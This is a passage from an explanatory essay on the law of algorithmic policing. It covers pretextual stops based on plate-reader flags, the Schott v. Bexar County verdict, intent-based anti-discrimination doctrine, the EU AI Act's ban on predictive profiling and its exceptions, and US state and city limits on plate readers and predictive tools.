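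This makes whisper stops based on Border Patrol tips easy to defend. If one turns up drugs, the prosecutor has to prove only the traffic violation to justify the stop, and a judge can treat questions about the software as irrelevant. In Texas, this hides stops prompted by flags among many ordinary ones. The Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff's Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search* counts 7.2 million traffic stops in the state in 2022, 6.8 million of them officially for traffic violations.

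The flag could still come up if the officer prolongs the stop. Since *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police have needed reasonable suspicion to keep a driver waiting for a drug dog longer than the traffic matter requires. An officer may rely on another agency's suspicion, but that agency's grounds have to hold up in court. It is simpler for the officer to cite the driver's nervousness. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Alek Schott near San Antonio in March 2022, told Schott that he gave warnings rather than tickets and was looking for smugglers. Babb questioned him for ten minutes, then called a dog because Schott was acting "real nervous". The dog handler's body camera shows the handler gesturing just before the dog jumped up at the truck.

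Schott sued Babb, the dog's handler, the sheriff and Bexar County in June 2023, and in September 2026 a jury found the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had committed no traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Press reports such as *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional* (Koithan, 2026) make it sound like a ruling on surveillance. If Schott's tyres had touched the line, *Whren* would have protected the stop, though not necessarily the long wait and the search.

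The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) also asked for an order against the county's practice, which may be harder to win. Kavanaugh also argued in the Los Angeles case that people whom police stopped in the past can sue for damages, but cannot get an order about future stops unless they are likely to be stopped again. A driver who passes through a county occasionally would struggle to show that.

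Some defendants have challenged the search of the camera records instead of the stop. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an Oklahoma judge suppressed evidence because a deputy had searched plate-reader records without a warrant. Before the search, the deputy had followed a rental car only because it had California plates. The same week, *Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data* (2026) reported that a judge in San Jose had dismissed a lawsuit seeking to require warrants for such searches. Tau and Burke say courts have generally upheld plate readers on public roads while limiting warrantless tracking by GPS or mobile phone.

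The outcome of this dispute matters more for pattern detection than for ordinary plate searches. Police could get a warrant for one suspect's movements, but not to scan everybody's journeys for unusual ones, because they have no evidence against most of the drivers.

### Discrimination without intent

Under *Whren*, complaints about race fall under the Fourteenth Amendment, where the plaintiff has to prove discriminatory intent. That requirement comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., that black applicants failed about four times as often as white ones. The Supreme Court held that the gap alone did not make the test unconstitutional. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the court upheld a death sentence in Georgia despite evidence that killers of white victims were four times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of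 black victims. As Goel and colleagues explain, the justices treated this evidence as largely irrelevant because it did not show what had happened in McCleskey's own case.

Software without a race field is therefore hard to challenge. Its designers can show that they left race out, and a proxy such as a route to the border has an obvious policing purpose. Showing that a police force kept using a detector after learning that it flags one group more often is not enough to prove intentional discrimination, since the court has required that officials act because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The *Floyd* plaintiffs succeeded partly because commanders had told officers whom to stop, and a detector is unlikely to leave such a record. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article about predictive policing at the US border, calls this unintentional discrimination that the law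 is ill-equipped to prevent.

Fixing the software may even be riskier than leaving it alone, because courts examine any deliberate use of race, including a correction like FairLOF's, far more strictly than unintended disparities.

A disparate-impact standard would change what each side has to prove. In the earlier example, software flags every overnight trip to the border region, and so flags 2% of drivers in group A and 10% in group B. Under the intent rule, a driver from B would probably lose. Under a disparate-impact rule, the driver would first show the fivefold gap. The agency would then have to justify the practice, presumably with hit rates. The driver could still win by proposing an equally effective method with a smaller gap, such as comparing each car with its own past trips. Agencies would have to record which stops began with a flag, what officers found and the race of the driver.

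Few people can use a rule against unintentional racial discrimination to challenge the police. Federal regulations under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applied such a rule to bodies that receive federal money, including most police departments, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under them. The Justice Department repealed its version of the rule in December 2025. Illinois state law allows such lawsuits against public bodies.

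Goel and colleagues propose that courts judge a programme of stops as a whole rather than one stop at a time, so that statistics about the programme would count. They also mention a more radical idea from the legal scholars Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares, that police should choose people to stop at random to avoid discrimination.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act restricts how police may predict crime, rather than when they may stop someone. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has barred companies from selling and police from using AI systems to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits.

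EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their location or movements. A system that rated drivers' risk of smuggling solely from their journeys would therefore probably be illegal. The AI Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that police should not rely on alone. Roermond's points for Romanian plates and small white German cars look very similar, although the police could argue that they were scoring cars rather than people.

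The ban has large gaps:

- Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.
- Place-based forecasts are generally outside the ban, according to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, because they do not assess an individual. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, make an exception for software that turns the score of an area into a score for the people who live there.
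- Customs officers may use software to estimate where drugs are likely to be, based on known trafficking routes.
- The word "solely" may leave out scores that also draw on evidence of specific offences, as London's Violence Harm Assessment does. (The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU law.)

Systems in these gaps may still count as high-risk under the Act, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

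The first exception resembles the American requirement for specific facts, but EU police need facts linking someone to a crime before they turn to the software. American officers can use the software first and then look for those facts, or for a traffic violation such as a broken tail light, to justify a stop.

### City and state limits

American cities' restrictions have mainly targeted predictive policing tools. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first to ban them. Later that year, Pittsburgh required council approval for such tools. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021.

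States have done more about plate readers, usually by limiting how long police can keep the data or who can see it. New Hampshire police must delete a reading within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Maine allows 21 days. Virginia set the same limit in 2025 and restricted what police may search the data for. Since 2016, California has barred its police from sharing readings with federal and out-of-state agencies, and since 2024 Illinois has barred sharing them to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Some towns have given up the cameras. In August 2026, Surprise, Arizona, shut down its plate readers during a scandal over misuse, and Greers Ferry, Arkansas, said it would remove its two readers, according to headlines collected by the Institute for Justice.

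Deletion rules affect outlier detection most directly, because software needs a record of past journeys to identify an unusual one. Three minutes of data cannot show where a car usually goes, but 21 days of data can show several weekend trips to the border. These state limits do not apply to cameras that the Border Patrol runs itself.
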